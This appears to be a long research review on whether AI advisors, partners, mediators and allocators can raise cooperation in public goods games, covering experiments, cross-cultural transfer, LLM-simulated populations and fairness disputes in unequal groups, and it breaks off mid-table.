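Møller and colleagues told their AI which behavior to encourage, but people who ask a chatbot for advice may get very different answers depending on which one they use. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, described the usual four-player, 20-token game to two chatbots, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 of its 100 answers. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 and everything in 54.

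Their main experiment studied people who had no AI advice but knew that others might have it. The participants, recruited through the University of Bonn, played the game once. The researchers told 81 of them that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI, and told 80 others that they couldn't use it themselves but some members of their group might.

| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
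| Gave | 9.5 tokens | 7.4 tokens |
| Expected others to give | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Thought others would consider appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |

Contributions were 22% lower when others might use AI. (The paper's figure of 29% is the same gap as a share of the lower amount.) The evidence is modest because the difference only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction.

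The drop in what people thought others would consider appropriate is much clearer statistically. What they expected others to give hardly changed, so the possibility of AI advice seems to have weakened the perceived norm more than it made people pessimistic about others' giving. Conditional cooperators were about equally common in both groups, but when AI was allowed, they raised their own contributions less for each extra token others gave.

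AI may not be the only cause. These participants also learned that a rule bound them but not everyone else, which could seem unfair whatever the rule was about. Giving every group member the same AI advisor would avoid that problem, though members might still suspect one another of following selfish advice.

### Talking to an AI partner

Conversation seems to work much better when the AI is the other player. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most with GPT-5.2 as their partner. Each student played seven games, and after each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing with the same partner.

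Without chat, students cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat of up to three minutes before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to only 85%. The AI nearly always cooperated first and rarely betrayed anyone who hadn't betrayed it, so the players had little to discuss after the first chat.

Students without chat slowly learned this for themselves. Between the first three games and the last three, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% to 52% without chat, and from 79% to 83% with one chat. The benefit of talking shrank from 45 percentage points to 30. The students without chat were at a different university from those who chatted with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos expected no difference between the two universities, and location alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

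Two-player games like this reward cooperation in a way that groups often can't, which is a bigger problem for our purposes. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both betrayed. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 37, a gain of 7. But if the partner then stopped cooperating, the betrayer earned 13 points less in every later round, and there were four more rounds on average. So even a selfish student did better by cooperating, as long as they believed the AI would retaliate. In a group, someone who withholds contributions to retaliate against a free rider also hurts the other cooperators.

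People seem to keep promises less often when they won't meet again. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, chatting briefly with a new partner before each round. They often agreed to cooperate and then didn't, and they broke promises to AI partners more often than promises to humans. In Anwar and Georgalos's games, where the partner stayed the same, students almost always kept their promises to cooperate.

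Wang and colleagues also compared AI partners with different instructions. People cooperated about as much with an AI that balanced its own interests against the common interest as they did with other people, but less with an AI that always kept its promises and cooperated. That AI may have been easier to exploit, since it did not respond to betrayal.

### Agreeing on a statement

An AI can also help people talk to one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group can endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay about the system, explains how it works:

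1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if holding an election.
4. Members rank the leading drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

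The process takes about 15 minutes per question. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the criticisms gave minority views more weight than their share of the group.

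None of this shows whether people would contribute more. People give up nothing by endorsing a statement about the voting age, and Wang and colleagues' participants readily broke agreements that required them to give something up. Vague wording could also hide a disagreement. A group might all agree that everyone should give a fair share, while the richest member means five coins out of ten and the others mean everything they have.

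Asking people whether they liked the discussion is also a weak test of an AI's effect on cooperation. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a study of groups deciding how to divide money between charities, cites earlier findings that satisfaction can be a poor guide to how well people reason or perform. In a fair test, groups would agree on a contribution rule with the AI's help and then play under it for many rounds.

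### A bot that sets an example

Mutzner and colleagues tested whether their programmed player could change the behaviour of the three people it played with. The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group. They told some groups that it was human and others that it was an AI. Players saw only the group's total contribution after each of the ten rounds.

Contributions fell from about 40–50 of each player's 100 tokens to 30–40 in every condition. The AI label had almost no effect (an estimated 0.4 tokens), and the margin of error ruled out effects larger than 5 tokens. That margin is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated 236 people as independent even though they played in about 80 groups.

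The bot's behaviour made no clear difference either. An example of full generosity might not impress people who think giving half is enough. Participants rated giving nothing as very inappropriate and giving half as fairly appropriate, but rated giving everything only slightly higher than giving half.

The study could also have missed a small effect. People gave about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had given on average in the previous round. A bot that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises that average by 33, so each person might give about 5 tokens more in the next round. With around 13 groups in each condition, random differences between groups could easily hide an effect of this size. The main statistical test also held the others' previous contributions constant, which would remove any effect the bot had by raising the total.

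### Bots that copy people

A bot could make giving more profitable by copying what a player does. Hintze and Adami (2024) explored this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, using a simulation with no human participants. The simulated players evolved over thousands of generations, and those who earned more left more copies of themselves.

AI agents that always cooperated did not make these players any more cooperative. When players could control the agents, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money. Only agents that copied the player helped. Cooperation then pays if:

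*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) / (*ρk* + 1)

Here *r* is the fund's multiplier, *k* is the number of other members, and *ρ* is the share of them that are copying agents. In a group of five with no agents, the multiplier must be at least 5, and at that level there is no dilemma. If half of the other members are copying agents, a multiplier of about 1.7 is enough.

In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, the formula requires at least two of the other three members to be copying agents. With two such agents, each token a player contributes leads to two more contributions, and the three tokens together return 1.2 tokens to the player.

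But the simulated agents copied only the player at the centre of each game. In a real group of two people and two bots, the bots can't fully copy both people. If each bot gives the average of the two people's contributions, an extra token from one person adds half a token from each bot. That person gets back only 0.8 tokens for the extra token, so they still lose by giving. In this four-player game, bots that copy the average make giving profitable only with one person and three bots. Someone would also have to supply the bots' tokens.

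The formula is therefore consistent with Mutzner and colleagues' results. Their groups had only one bot and a multiplier of 1.5, so giving would not have been profitable even if the bot had copied one person perfectly.

### When people can single out the AI

The label may have had no effect in Mutzner and colleagues' groups because players couldn't reward or penalise anyone individually. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied a game in which players could. The researchers put 2,234 people in the United States into groups of three and had them divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two members could make a deal and leave out the third. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI to the others.

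In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human. Other players left them out of deals a little more often, but about 71% of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals that included them. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind initially offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap didn't shrink noticeably over the ten rounds.

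The effect was also about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person. Someone who sends an AI to bargain for them might therefore get a worse deal, even if the AI bargains exactly as they would. However, the game involved dividing money, not contributing it, and the "AI" players were people, who may bargain differently from real AI systems. People in other countries may also treat machines differently. Still, an AI mediator might publish individual contributions to expose free riders, which would also make it easier to treat AI delegates worse.

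### Handing over the decision

A mediator in the strict game-theory sense avoids some of these problems because it plays for everyone who delegates to it. With such a mediator, the language models tested by Tewolde and colleagues earned about 70% of the possible gain from cooperation. They earned 80% with contracts, in which players agree to pay one another depending on what they do. They earned 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and 23% to 32% when they were shown their partners' past behaviour.

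The weaker models lowered the average. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash earned about 87% of the possible gain and GPT-4o only 24%. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. In a simulation where users switched to whichever models earned the most, mediation reached 100% of the possible gain.

The models did worse in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to a mediator proposed by a model was stable (no player could gain by backing out alone) 80% to 89% of the time. The rate was about 22% lower in the public goods game, where two of the six models often proposed mediators that failed.

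All the players in this study were models, and most never cooperated without help. People usually start by giving something, so a mediator would have less to add. People may also refuse to delegate for reasons a points-maximising model doesn't have, such as not wanting to lose control.

### Evidence from lasting groups

Of these methods, the plain message has the best evidence from groups of people over many rounds. It raised earnings for most of the 20 rounds that followed, though its effect faded throughout. The AI chats helped groups of about the same size, but mainly in the first of five rounds and in a game where giving could be in a player's own interest. One chat was enough for lasting cooperation with an AI partner, but only in pairs.

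Bots that take part seem to need some power over the group to raise cooperation. In an experiment with 1,024 people, Shirado and Christakis (2020, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*) added bots to networks of people playing a public goods game. Bots that changed who was connected to whom raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% and outperformed the other kinds of bot in the study.

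An AI that can only talk might help most at a fresh start, such as the beginning of a fishing season or budget year. A public appeal could quickly raise contributions then, but the group would probably need fair shares or penalties to keep them high.

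## Would a policy learned in one society work in another?

Koster and colleagues trained two allocators, both using data only from people in the United Kingdom and the United States. They advertised the voting study only to people in those countries, and recruited 4,952 people there through the website Prolific for the common-pool study. They collected no demographic data, so they can't tell whether the AI worked better for some kinds of people than for others, and they don't know whether their results would hold elsewhere.

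No published experiment seems to compare how a trained allocator performs in different societies, so the arguments for and against transfer are inferences from other evidence.

The choice of countries may have favoured an AI that penalises free riders. When Herrmann and colleagues let players punish one another, contributions rose by 8.7 tokens in Boston and 8.1 in Nottingham, the second and third largest increases among 16 participant pools. If people respond to an AI's penalties much as they respond to one another's, both allocators learned from players who were unusually responsive to penalties.

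### Why it might transfer

Researchers using contribution tables have found conditional cooperation to be common in every society they have studied. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* also cites a survey of 1,506 studies that found little variation in cooperation across 70 societies. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, the gaps between participant pools were widest when students could punish one another. The pools' average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens without punishment and from 5.7 to 18.0 with it.

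An allocator takes the power to punish away from the members, so they can't fine generous strangers. This would remove one likely cause of low contributions in places such as Athens and Muscat.

An allocator can also make people's expectations of each other irrelevant. If it returns 1.6 tokens to each member for every token they put in, someone who gives all 20 ends the round with 32, whatever the others do. People who expect others to give little then have as much reason to give as people who expect others to give a lot.

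Under the rule that the vote-trained allocator learned, this guarantee holds only when everyone starts with the same amount. The rule mostly pays people by the fraction of their coins that they give, so a rich player's best choice depends on how much the others give. In a group with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, ignoring the penalty for giving less than half, a rich player who gives everything receives 11.7 coins if the three poorer players give one coin between them. That is more than the 10 the rich player could have kept. If the poorer players give two coins in total, the rich player receives only 9.6. A rich player in such a group therefore has a reason to give when they expect very little from the others, but to keep their money when they expect generosity.

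### Why it might not

A player's expectations about the allocator matter even when their expectations about the other members don't. A player may suspect that the allocator will keep their money or pass it to a favourite. A token returns 1.6 if the allocator pays what it should and nothing if it doesn't, so giving is worthwhile only if the player thinks the chance of payment is above 62.5%. People who have dealt with corrupt officials might start below that figure. Reliable payments could win them over within a few rounds, especially if everyone can see what the others receive. The players in Koster and colleagues' study didn't know that an AI was involved, so the study leaves open whether people would trust one.

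People who resent an allocator's penalty can retaliate by no longer contributing, though they can't take revenge on another member. How much damage this does depends on the game. If the allocator pays everyone 1.6 times what they put in, a player who gives nothing doesn't reduce what the others receive. But in the common-pool game, if a player receives 50 units and returns none, the next round's pool is 50 units smaller than if they had returned the sustainable 36 or so, a loss equal to a quarter of the pool's maximum size. This kind of retaliation would therefore be a bigger problem for an AI managing a fishery than for one paying out a bonus.

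The virtual players used in training are another weak point. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models of people can predict quite poorly outside the data they learned from. Imitation also misses sudden shifts in a whole group's behaviour. Their example is the telephone, which people adopted rapidly once enough others had one. A virtual player trained only on groups whose cooperation declined slowly could not predict that a new rule would suddenly lead to full cooperation or a boycott.

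The common-pool study offers some reassurance. Its virtual players accurately predicted how people would behave under the simple rule distilled from the AI, although Koster and colleagues had not trained them on any games with that rule. But they had been trained on data from the same population, whereas in another society both the rule and the population would be new to them.

### One cut-off in 16 participant pools

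Different starting points matter most when a rule has a fixed threshold. The vote-trained allocator returned almost nothing to people who gave less than about half of their coins. Suppose it had applied this rule to the students in Herrmann and colleagues' study, with a strict cut-off at 10 of their 20 tokens.

Without punishment, only five of the 16 pools averaged 10 tokens or more: Copenhagen, Dnipropetrovsk, Minsk, St. Gallen and Muscat. In the other 11, a student who gave exactly the average would have received nothing. In Melbourne, where the average was 4.9, at least 51% of contributions must have been below the 10-token cut-off, because if half had reached it, the average would have been at least 5. In Copenhagen, where the average was 11.5, the share below the cut-off could have been much smaller, but we can't work out how small from the average alone.

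The money the allocator withholds goes to those who contributed more. The table shows the result in two groups whose members all start with 20 tokens.

| | Three give 12, one gives 4 | Three give 4, one gives 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund after 60% growth | 64 | 38.4 |
| **Shares by contribution** | | |
| Each person who gave 12 receives | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Each person who gave 4 receives | 6.4 | 6.4 |
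| **Shares with the cut-off** | | |
| Each person who gave 12 receives | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Each person who gave 4 receives | 0 | 0 |

In the first group, the cut-off penalises one unusual member and gives each of the others about 2 extra tokens. In the second, it takes everything from three ordinary members and gives it to the fourth, who ends the round with 46.4 tokens while the other three have 16 each. If the groups voted on the rule after one round, the first would probably keep it and the second reject it. An allocator that had learned from votes in the second society might have set a lower cut-off.

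The rule might still work there. If one of the three low contributors switched to giving 12, they would end the round with 33.6 tokens instead of 16. People who care mainly about money would soon learn this, and contributions could rise faster than in the first group. Others might feel robbed by a stranger's rule and keep all their tokens from then on.

A group's contributions before the rule is introduced may not predict how it will react, since earlier contributions poorly predicted how the 16 pools would respond to peer punishment. The pools might not differ in the same way under an AI's penalties, though, because much of the difference could come from students punishing contributors, which an AI that assigned the penalties would prevent.

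### Exploiting machines in Japan and the United States

People in different countries may also treat an AI differently. Karpus and colleagues compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States from their earlier study. Each person played one game once, with either a human or an AI that the researchers described as being developed to reason like a human.

Some played a prisoner's dilemma, and others played a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could stop immediately, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

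The American participants cooperated significantly less with the AI than with people, whereas the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. The Americans felt bad about exploiting a person but not about exploiting a machine, while the Japanese participants felt much the same about exploiting either. The result in Japan surprised Karpus and colleagues, who had predicted that people in both countries would exploit the AI more than they would exploit humans.

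If this difference extends to allocators, an AI trained on Americans might learn to guard against more exploitation than it would face in Japan. It may not extend to them, because someone who cheats an allocator usually takes money from the other members, and an American might feel guilty about that. The Japanese participants played in 2021, before chatbots became widely popular, and attitudes in either country may have changed since.

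### Learning a group's values by watching it

An AI could first learn how the members of a new group treat one another, instead of bringing a fixed policy to the group. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with inverse reinforcement learning. An AI that uses this method works out what goals would explain people's actions, then pursues those goals itself instead of just copying the actions. This allows it to act in situations it has never observed.

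Oliveira and colleagues recruited 190 White and 110 Latino residents of the United States to play a cooking game. Two chefs earned points for delivering onion soup, and one had a much shorter walk to the onions. That chef could pass onions to the other, but lost time by doing so. In the first round, Latino participants playing the chef nearer the onions shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The other chef was always a computer program, though participants didn't know this.

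AIs that each learned from one group acquired that group's average level of altruism and applied it to new tasks, so an AI can learn a difference between groups without anyone describing it. But both groups lived in the same country, and altruism varied so much within each group that the standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) were larger than the averages. An AI that treated every member like the average member would misjudge many of them.

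An AI mediator could also mistake the effects of recent experience for culture. When the program helped participants in the second round, they shared about twice as many onions in the third as in the first. That change is at least as large as the initial difference between the two groups. An AI that arrived just after a dispute might classify a normally generous group as selfish.

Even an AI that learned a group's values perfectly would only know how its members already behave. In a group where everyone gives 3 tokens out of 20, it might learn that 3 is enough. A mediator would need another goal, such as raising the group's earnings in ways its members accept.

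### Five ways to design for several societies

Researchers could train one policy on data from many societies, or fit a separate one to each. The table compares five designs. Nobody has tested them against one another, so the problems in the last column are predictions.

| Design | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One policy trained on pooled data | Games from many societies, in balanced numbers | Suits the average society, or the one with the most data |
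| One policy trained for the worst-off society | A reliable estimate of the results in every society | One badly measured society decides the policy for all |
| Local retraining | Thousands of local players, and new data as norms change | Learns from a sample that doesn't represent the community |
| A policy that adapts during play | Memory, and training on very different groups | Misreads the first rounds, or lowers its standards too far |
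| A simple rule with local settings | A few dozen local groups for each setting | Has no setting for the difference that matters |

If a policy is trained on pooled data from several societies and 90% of the games come from the United States, it will mostly suit Americans. Balancing the data helps, but a compromise can still suit nobody. If people in one society accept a cut-off of 4 tokens and people in another accept 12, a cut-off of 8 would seem harsh to the first group and lax to the second.

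Suppose one policy achieves 90%, 80% and 30% of the possible surplus in three societies, and another achieves 65%, 60% and 55%. Training for the best average would favor the first policy (67% against 60%), while training for the worst-off society would favor the second. Training for the worst-off society protects people who would do badly under the pooled policy, but it makes measurement errors more harmful. If the 30% came from ten groups that happened to do badly, the other two societies would give up a lot of surplus for nothing.

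Retraining an AI mediator for each society could require many local players. Koster and colleagues trained their first common-pool AI on 537 four-player games, with 2,148 player places in total. That is nearly twice the number of people in Herrmann and colleagues' entire 16-pool experiment. Filling those places at the study's average pay of about £15 an hour, for sessions of 15 to 35 minutes, would cost roughly £8,000 to £19,000. A government could easily afford that, but an irrigation cooperative with 60 members could not find 2,000 people who share its norms. Researchers might need less data if they started from a pooled policy and adjusted it locally, though this too is untested.

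An AI with a memory could adapt by judging members against their own group's standards. For example, it could penalise anyone who gives less than 75% of the group's average from the previous round. The threshold would be 3.7 tokens in a group that averages 4.9, and 8.6 in one that averages 11.5. This would avoid penalising most members of a low-giving group at the start. But if everyone gives 80% of the previous average, they all meet the threshold every round while contributions fall towards zero. The AI could prevent this by never lowering the threshold, or by raising it slowly once most members meet it.

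To learn when to do this, the AI would have to train with groups that behave very differently from one another. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method with two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated players adapt quickly to the current policy. In the outer loop, the policy changes slowly over many successive sets of players. Researchers could base those players on many societies. A pooled policy with a memory might then learn to tell groups apart on its own.

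The simple rule that Koster and colleagues distilled from their common-pool AI has one number that a community could choose, the exponent that controls how full the pool must be before everyone gets an equal share. When the pool holds 180 of a possible 200 units, a player who returned nothing in the last round receives 4.4 units with the researchers' exponent of 22. They would receive about 27 with an exponent of 5 and about 41 with an exponent of 1.

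Koster and colleagues tested exponents from below 0.01 to almost 150 on virtual players that simulated Britons and Americans, and 22 worked best. Testing five values in another society, with 40 groups of four for each, would take 800 people. Group members could also vote on the exponent after trying two or three values. But a lower exponent is more lenient towards everyone who returns little, including both free riders and people too poor to return more. A society that wants to be lenient only towards the poor would need a different rule.

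This design still seems the best starting point. It needs less data than local retraining, and people can understand a rule like this before they agree to it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* also recommends using rules that people can inspect, rather than an opaque AI, for public decisions.

Simple models may also transfer better to new settings. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses evidence that flexible machine-learning models predicted people's choices between risky options better than economic models did within one setting, but worse when researchers applied them to another. This supports the design only indirectly, because those models predicted people's choices rather than providing rules for dividing money.

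### Could language models stand in for local players?

All five designs need data from many societies, which is expensive to collect. Language models could provide it cheaply if they could imitate people from each society well enough.

In an encouraging early study, *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) used web searches to write cultural profiles of six small-scale societies, then had GPT-3.5 play a member of each. It decided how to share a day's wage with another person and which offers to accept. The simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, were more self-interested than the simulated Aché, who share food widely. The results broadly resembled data from real people where such data existed. But published experiments with several of these societies are well known, so the model's training data or the web pages may have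 included their results.

Models have done worse in larger tests. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday situations. The predicted differences between societies were on average less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting, which have little bearing on an allocator's decisions.

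Even if a model ranked Herrmann and colleagues' 16 pools correctly, shrinking the differences in contributions by half in the same way would make the pools' averages appear to range from 6.7 to 10.0 tokens instead of from 4.9 to 11.5. An AI trained on such simulated players would have little basis for treating Melbourne and Copenhagen differently.

Asking in the local language helped modestly. It removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, but the extra variation was not always accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. Newer models may do better. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether these four lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

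Language models also make simulated people within each country too alike. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that simulated answers to a values survey clustered much more tightly than real ones. This matters for a public goods game, where one free rider can change how a whole group behaves. The study proposes building simulated populations from the spread of answers in real surveys, instead of asking a model to play a typical citizen.

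Training a model on national data can create other distortions. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) tuned a small language model separately for 16 countries, using only whether each country's survey scores for trust, patience, altruism and three other traits were above or below zero. The United States was not below zero on any of the six traits and Mexico was below zero on all of them, so the simulated Mexicans learned to prefer the opposite answer to the simulated Americans in every one of 658 scenarios. The tuned models kept the differences in trust that the researchers had built in (rank correlation of 0.74 with the original scores), but the study did not resolve whether the models' answers matched those of people in those countries.

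An allocator's virtual players must also react realistically from round to round. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had small open models play the usual four-player game. In the first round, eight of the 11 models gave about as much as people do. By the tenth round, none did, and seven were giving more than they had in the first. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could measure the effect.

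Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared models from a single family with the St. Gallen students studied by Herrmann and colleagues. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, whereas the students' fell. An allocator trained on such models would rarely see the decline in contributions it was supposed to prevent. Models may also enforce cooperation differently from people, who mostly punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models relied mainly on rewards.

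Translating a model's instructions into another language does not reliably make it act like people from that culture. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation collapsed faster when models played a public goods game in Vietnamese. Yet Martinsson and colleagues found about as much conditional cooperation among people in Vietnam as in richer countries. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cautions against reading such differences as cultural, because translated instructions also differ in wording. Even swapping the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points in a study by Bin Tareaf.

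Language models could still help researchers find weaknesses in a rule before anyone plays under it. They could simulate groups that start by giving 2 tokens, refuse to give after a penalty or distrust the allocator, to test whether cooperation recovers under the rule. But only people from the community can show which of these groups their community resembles.

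## What if members of one group disagree about what is fair?

A rule with local settings suits a community whose members want roughly the same setting. But long-time residents and recent immigrants who pay into one school fund may follow different norms, and so may farmers who share a canal but have farms of very different sizes. Each side can then give what it thinks it owes and still look like a free rider to the other.

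People from the same society can disagree in this way simply because one of them is richer or gains more from the fund.

### Which norms do unequal groups enforce?

In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) had 210 people in Amsterdam play ten rounds of a public good game in fixed groups of three. In the equal groups, each member had 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the shared fund paid 0.5 to each member. In two other kinds of group, one member had 40 tokens and could give up to 40 in one kind and up to 20 in the other. In a fourth kind, everyone had 20 tokens, but one member received 0.75 for each token in the fund.

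The researchers also asked 225 students who weren't playing what would be fair. One question was what two members should give if the third gave less than the maximum. For equal groups, 74% of the answers were that everyone should give the same. For unequal groups, no rule accounted for more than 36% of the answers. Some students favoured equal contributions, some favoured contributions in proportion to wealth or benefit, and others wanted everyone to end up with the same earnings.

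The table gives average contributions in tokens. The "advantaged" member is the one with more tokens or a higher return.

| | Others, no punishment | Advantaged member, no punishment | Others, with punishment | Advantaged member, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group | 4.2 | – | 16.2 | – |
| One has 40 tokens but can give only 20 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| One has 40 tokens and can give them all | 7.5 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 28.3 |
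| One gains more from the fund | 8.6 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 14.6 |

Reuben and Riedl inferred the norm behind the punishment by looking for the ratio of contributions that best explained who punished whom in groups that fell short of full cooperation. When the rich member could give all 40 tokens, rich and poor both punished as if the rich member owed about twice as much as the others. Capping the rich member's contribution at 20 tokens led both to punish as if everyone owed the same amount, even though the rich member still had twice as much money.

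Members disagreed when one of them gained more from the fund. That member punished the others as if everyone owed the same, while the others punished as if that member owed twice as much. The estimate of twice as much is unreliable, because it moved towards equal contributions when the researchers included the fully cooperative groups.

The disagreement was about whether one member should earn more than the others. If all three give 20 tokens, the advantaged member earns 45 and the others earn 30 each. If the other two give only 10 each, all three earn 30. Those two therefore gain no tokens by holding back together, but they stop the advantaged member from earning more than they do.

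Other studies are less encouraging about punishment in unequal groups. In *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment*, punishment raised contributions when members started with equal amounts but not when the amounts were unequal. The best contribution in that game was between nothing and everything, so members could not simply agree that everyone should give the maximum.

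Punishment can also start a feud. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) let people retaliate against those who punished them. Punished members were much more likely to retaliate when the group benefited unequally from the fund than when everyone benefited equally. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the feuds cost as much as the extra cooperation earned. An AI that took over the penalties could prevent such feuds, but it would have to choose whose norm to enforce.

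### What groups choose when they can talk

In *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017) gave people a friendlier way to settle such a conflict. In their experiment, 246 students in Lyon played 20 rounds in groups of six, and each student received 20 tokens per round. In mixed groups, every token put in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of three members and 0.2 to each of the other three. Members could also reward one another, spending 0.5 tokens for every 1.5 the recipient gained. Some groups could chat before rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16.

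Chatting raised average contributions from 5.4 to 19.6 tokens in groups whose members benefited equally, but only from 7.0 to 14.0 in mixed groups. Yet 16 of the 17 mixed groups that could chat settled on a rule that kept people contributing. The table shows their choices, with earnings before any rewards.

| Rule | Each high-return member earns | Each low-return member earns | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
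| Everyone gives 20 | 48 | 24 | 4 |
| High-return members give 20, the others 5 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| High-return members give 20, the others 10 | 36 | 28 | 3 |
| Another rule | – | – | 3 |
| Cooperation collapsed | – | – | 1 |

Most groups gave up some possible earnings for equality, even though high-return members had earned their position by doing better on an earlier task. After the game, low-return members agreed more than high-return members that everyone should earn about the same.

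In principle, everyone could have given 20 tokens and the high-return members could have compensated the others with rewards. Groups rarely discussed this, and both kinds of member received about the same number of reward points.

The experiment may understate what compensation could do, because nobody could gain more than 20 tokens a round from rewards. If everyone gave 20, the largest possible reward would raise a low-return member from 24 tokens to 44. But if low-return members gave only 5 and everyone exchanged rewards equally, each person could earn about 43. Low-return members therefore had little to gain from the more productive arrangement of everyone giving 20. An AI allocator could transfer larger amounts without relying on high-return members to volunteer them.

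### Cooperating with the wrong group

Members can also disagree about whom they should cooperate with. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, Kitakaji and Inaba (2026) put 120 people into groups of six, each made up of two groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, each member divided 40 points between themselves, a local fund for their own group of three and a wider fund for all six. Each point in the local fund gave two-thirds of a point to each of three people, or 2 in total. Each point in the wider fund gave half a point to each of six people, or 3 in total.

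Each person earns 120 points if everyone gives everything to the wider fund, and 80 if everyone gives everything locally. But if one trio gives everything locally while the other gives everything to the wider fund, the local givers earn 140 each and the others earn 60. The local givers have kept nothing for themselves, so their own trio could praise them for loyalty while the other trio calls them free riders.

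| Average share of points | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 52.6% | 25.2% |
| Given to the local fund | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Given to the wider fund | 21.0% | 43.8% |

With punishment, some groups moved towards wider cooperation and others towards local cooperation. Average earnings, after the cost of punishment, did not differ significantly with and without punishment. In an earlier experiment by Otten and colleagues, punishment raised cooperation in this kind of game only if people had first played the ordinary version. The researchers attributed this to disagreement about which fund people should support.

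An AI that imitated the punishment in these groups might learn from one group to enforce local loyalty and from another to enforce wider cooperation. It could also mistake people who gave generously to the "wrong" fund for free riders.

People bring such loyalties from outside the laboratory. In Romano, Sutter and colleagues' *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), 18,411 people each decided 12 times how much of 10 units to give to a new partner, who would receive double what was given. Partners were compatriots, foreigners or people of unknown nationality.

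People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. It was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and similar whether or not people expected their choices to become public. It had no clear link to the rule of law, religion or the cultural distance between countries. Country estimates ranged from 0.05 standard deviations in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but people within a country varied much more than countries did.

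Most participants made hypothetical choices, but using real money in Brazil, India and Poland made no detectable difference. Romano and colleagues also found that the bias came from favouring compatriots rather than wanting to harm foreigners. An AI managing a fund shared by several nationalities will therefore probably encounter some favouritism almost anywhere, but it won't necessarily reflect hostility.

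### What should the AI aim at?

Suppose four households share the cost of flood defences, and one lives beside the river. Each household has 20 tokens. Every token spent on the defences is worth 0.8 to the riverside household and 0.3 to each of the other three, or 1.7 in total. The three households further away think whoever benefits most should pay, while the riverside household thinks everyone should pay the same.

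The AI can choose any of these rules, and we'll assume that everyone complies.

| Rule | Riverside household ends with | Each other household ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 20 | 20 | 80 |
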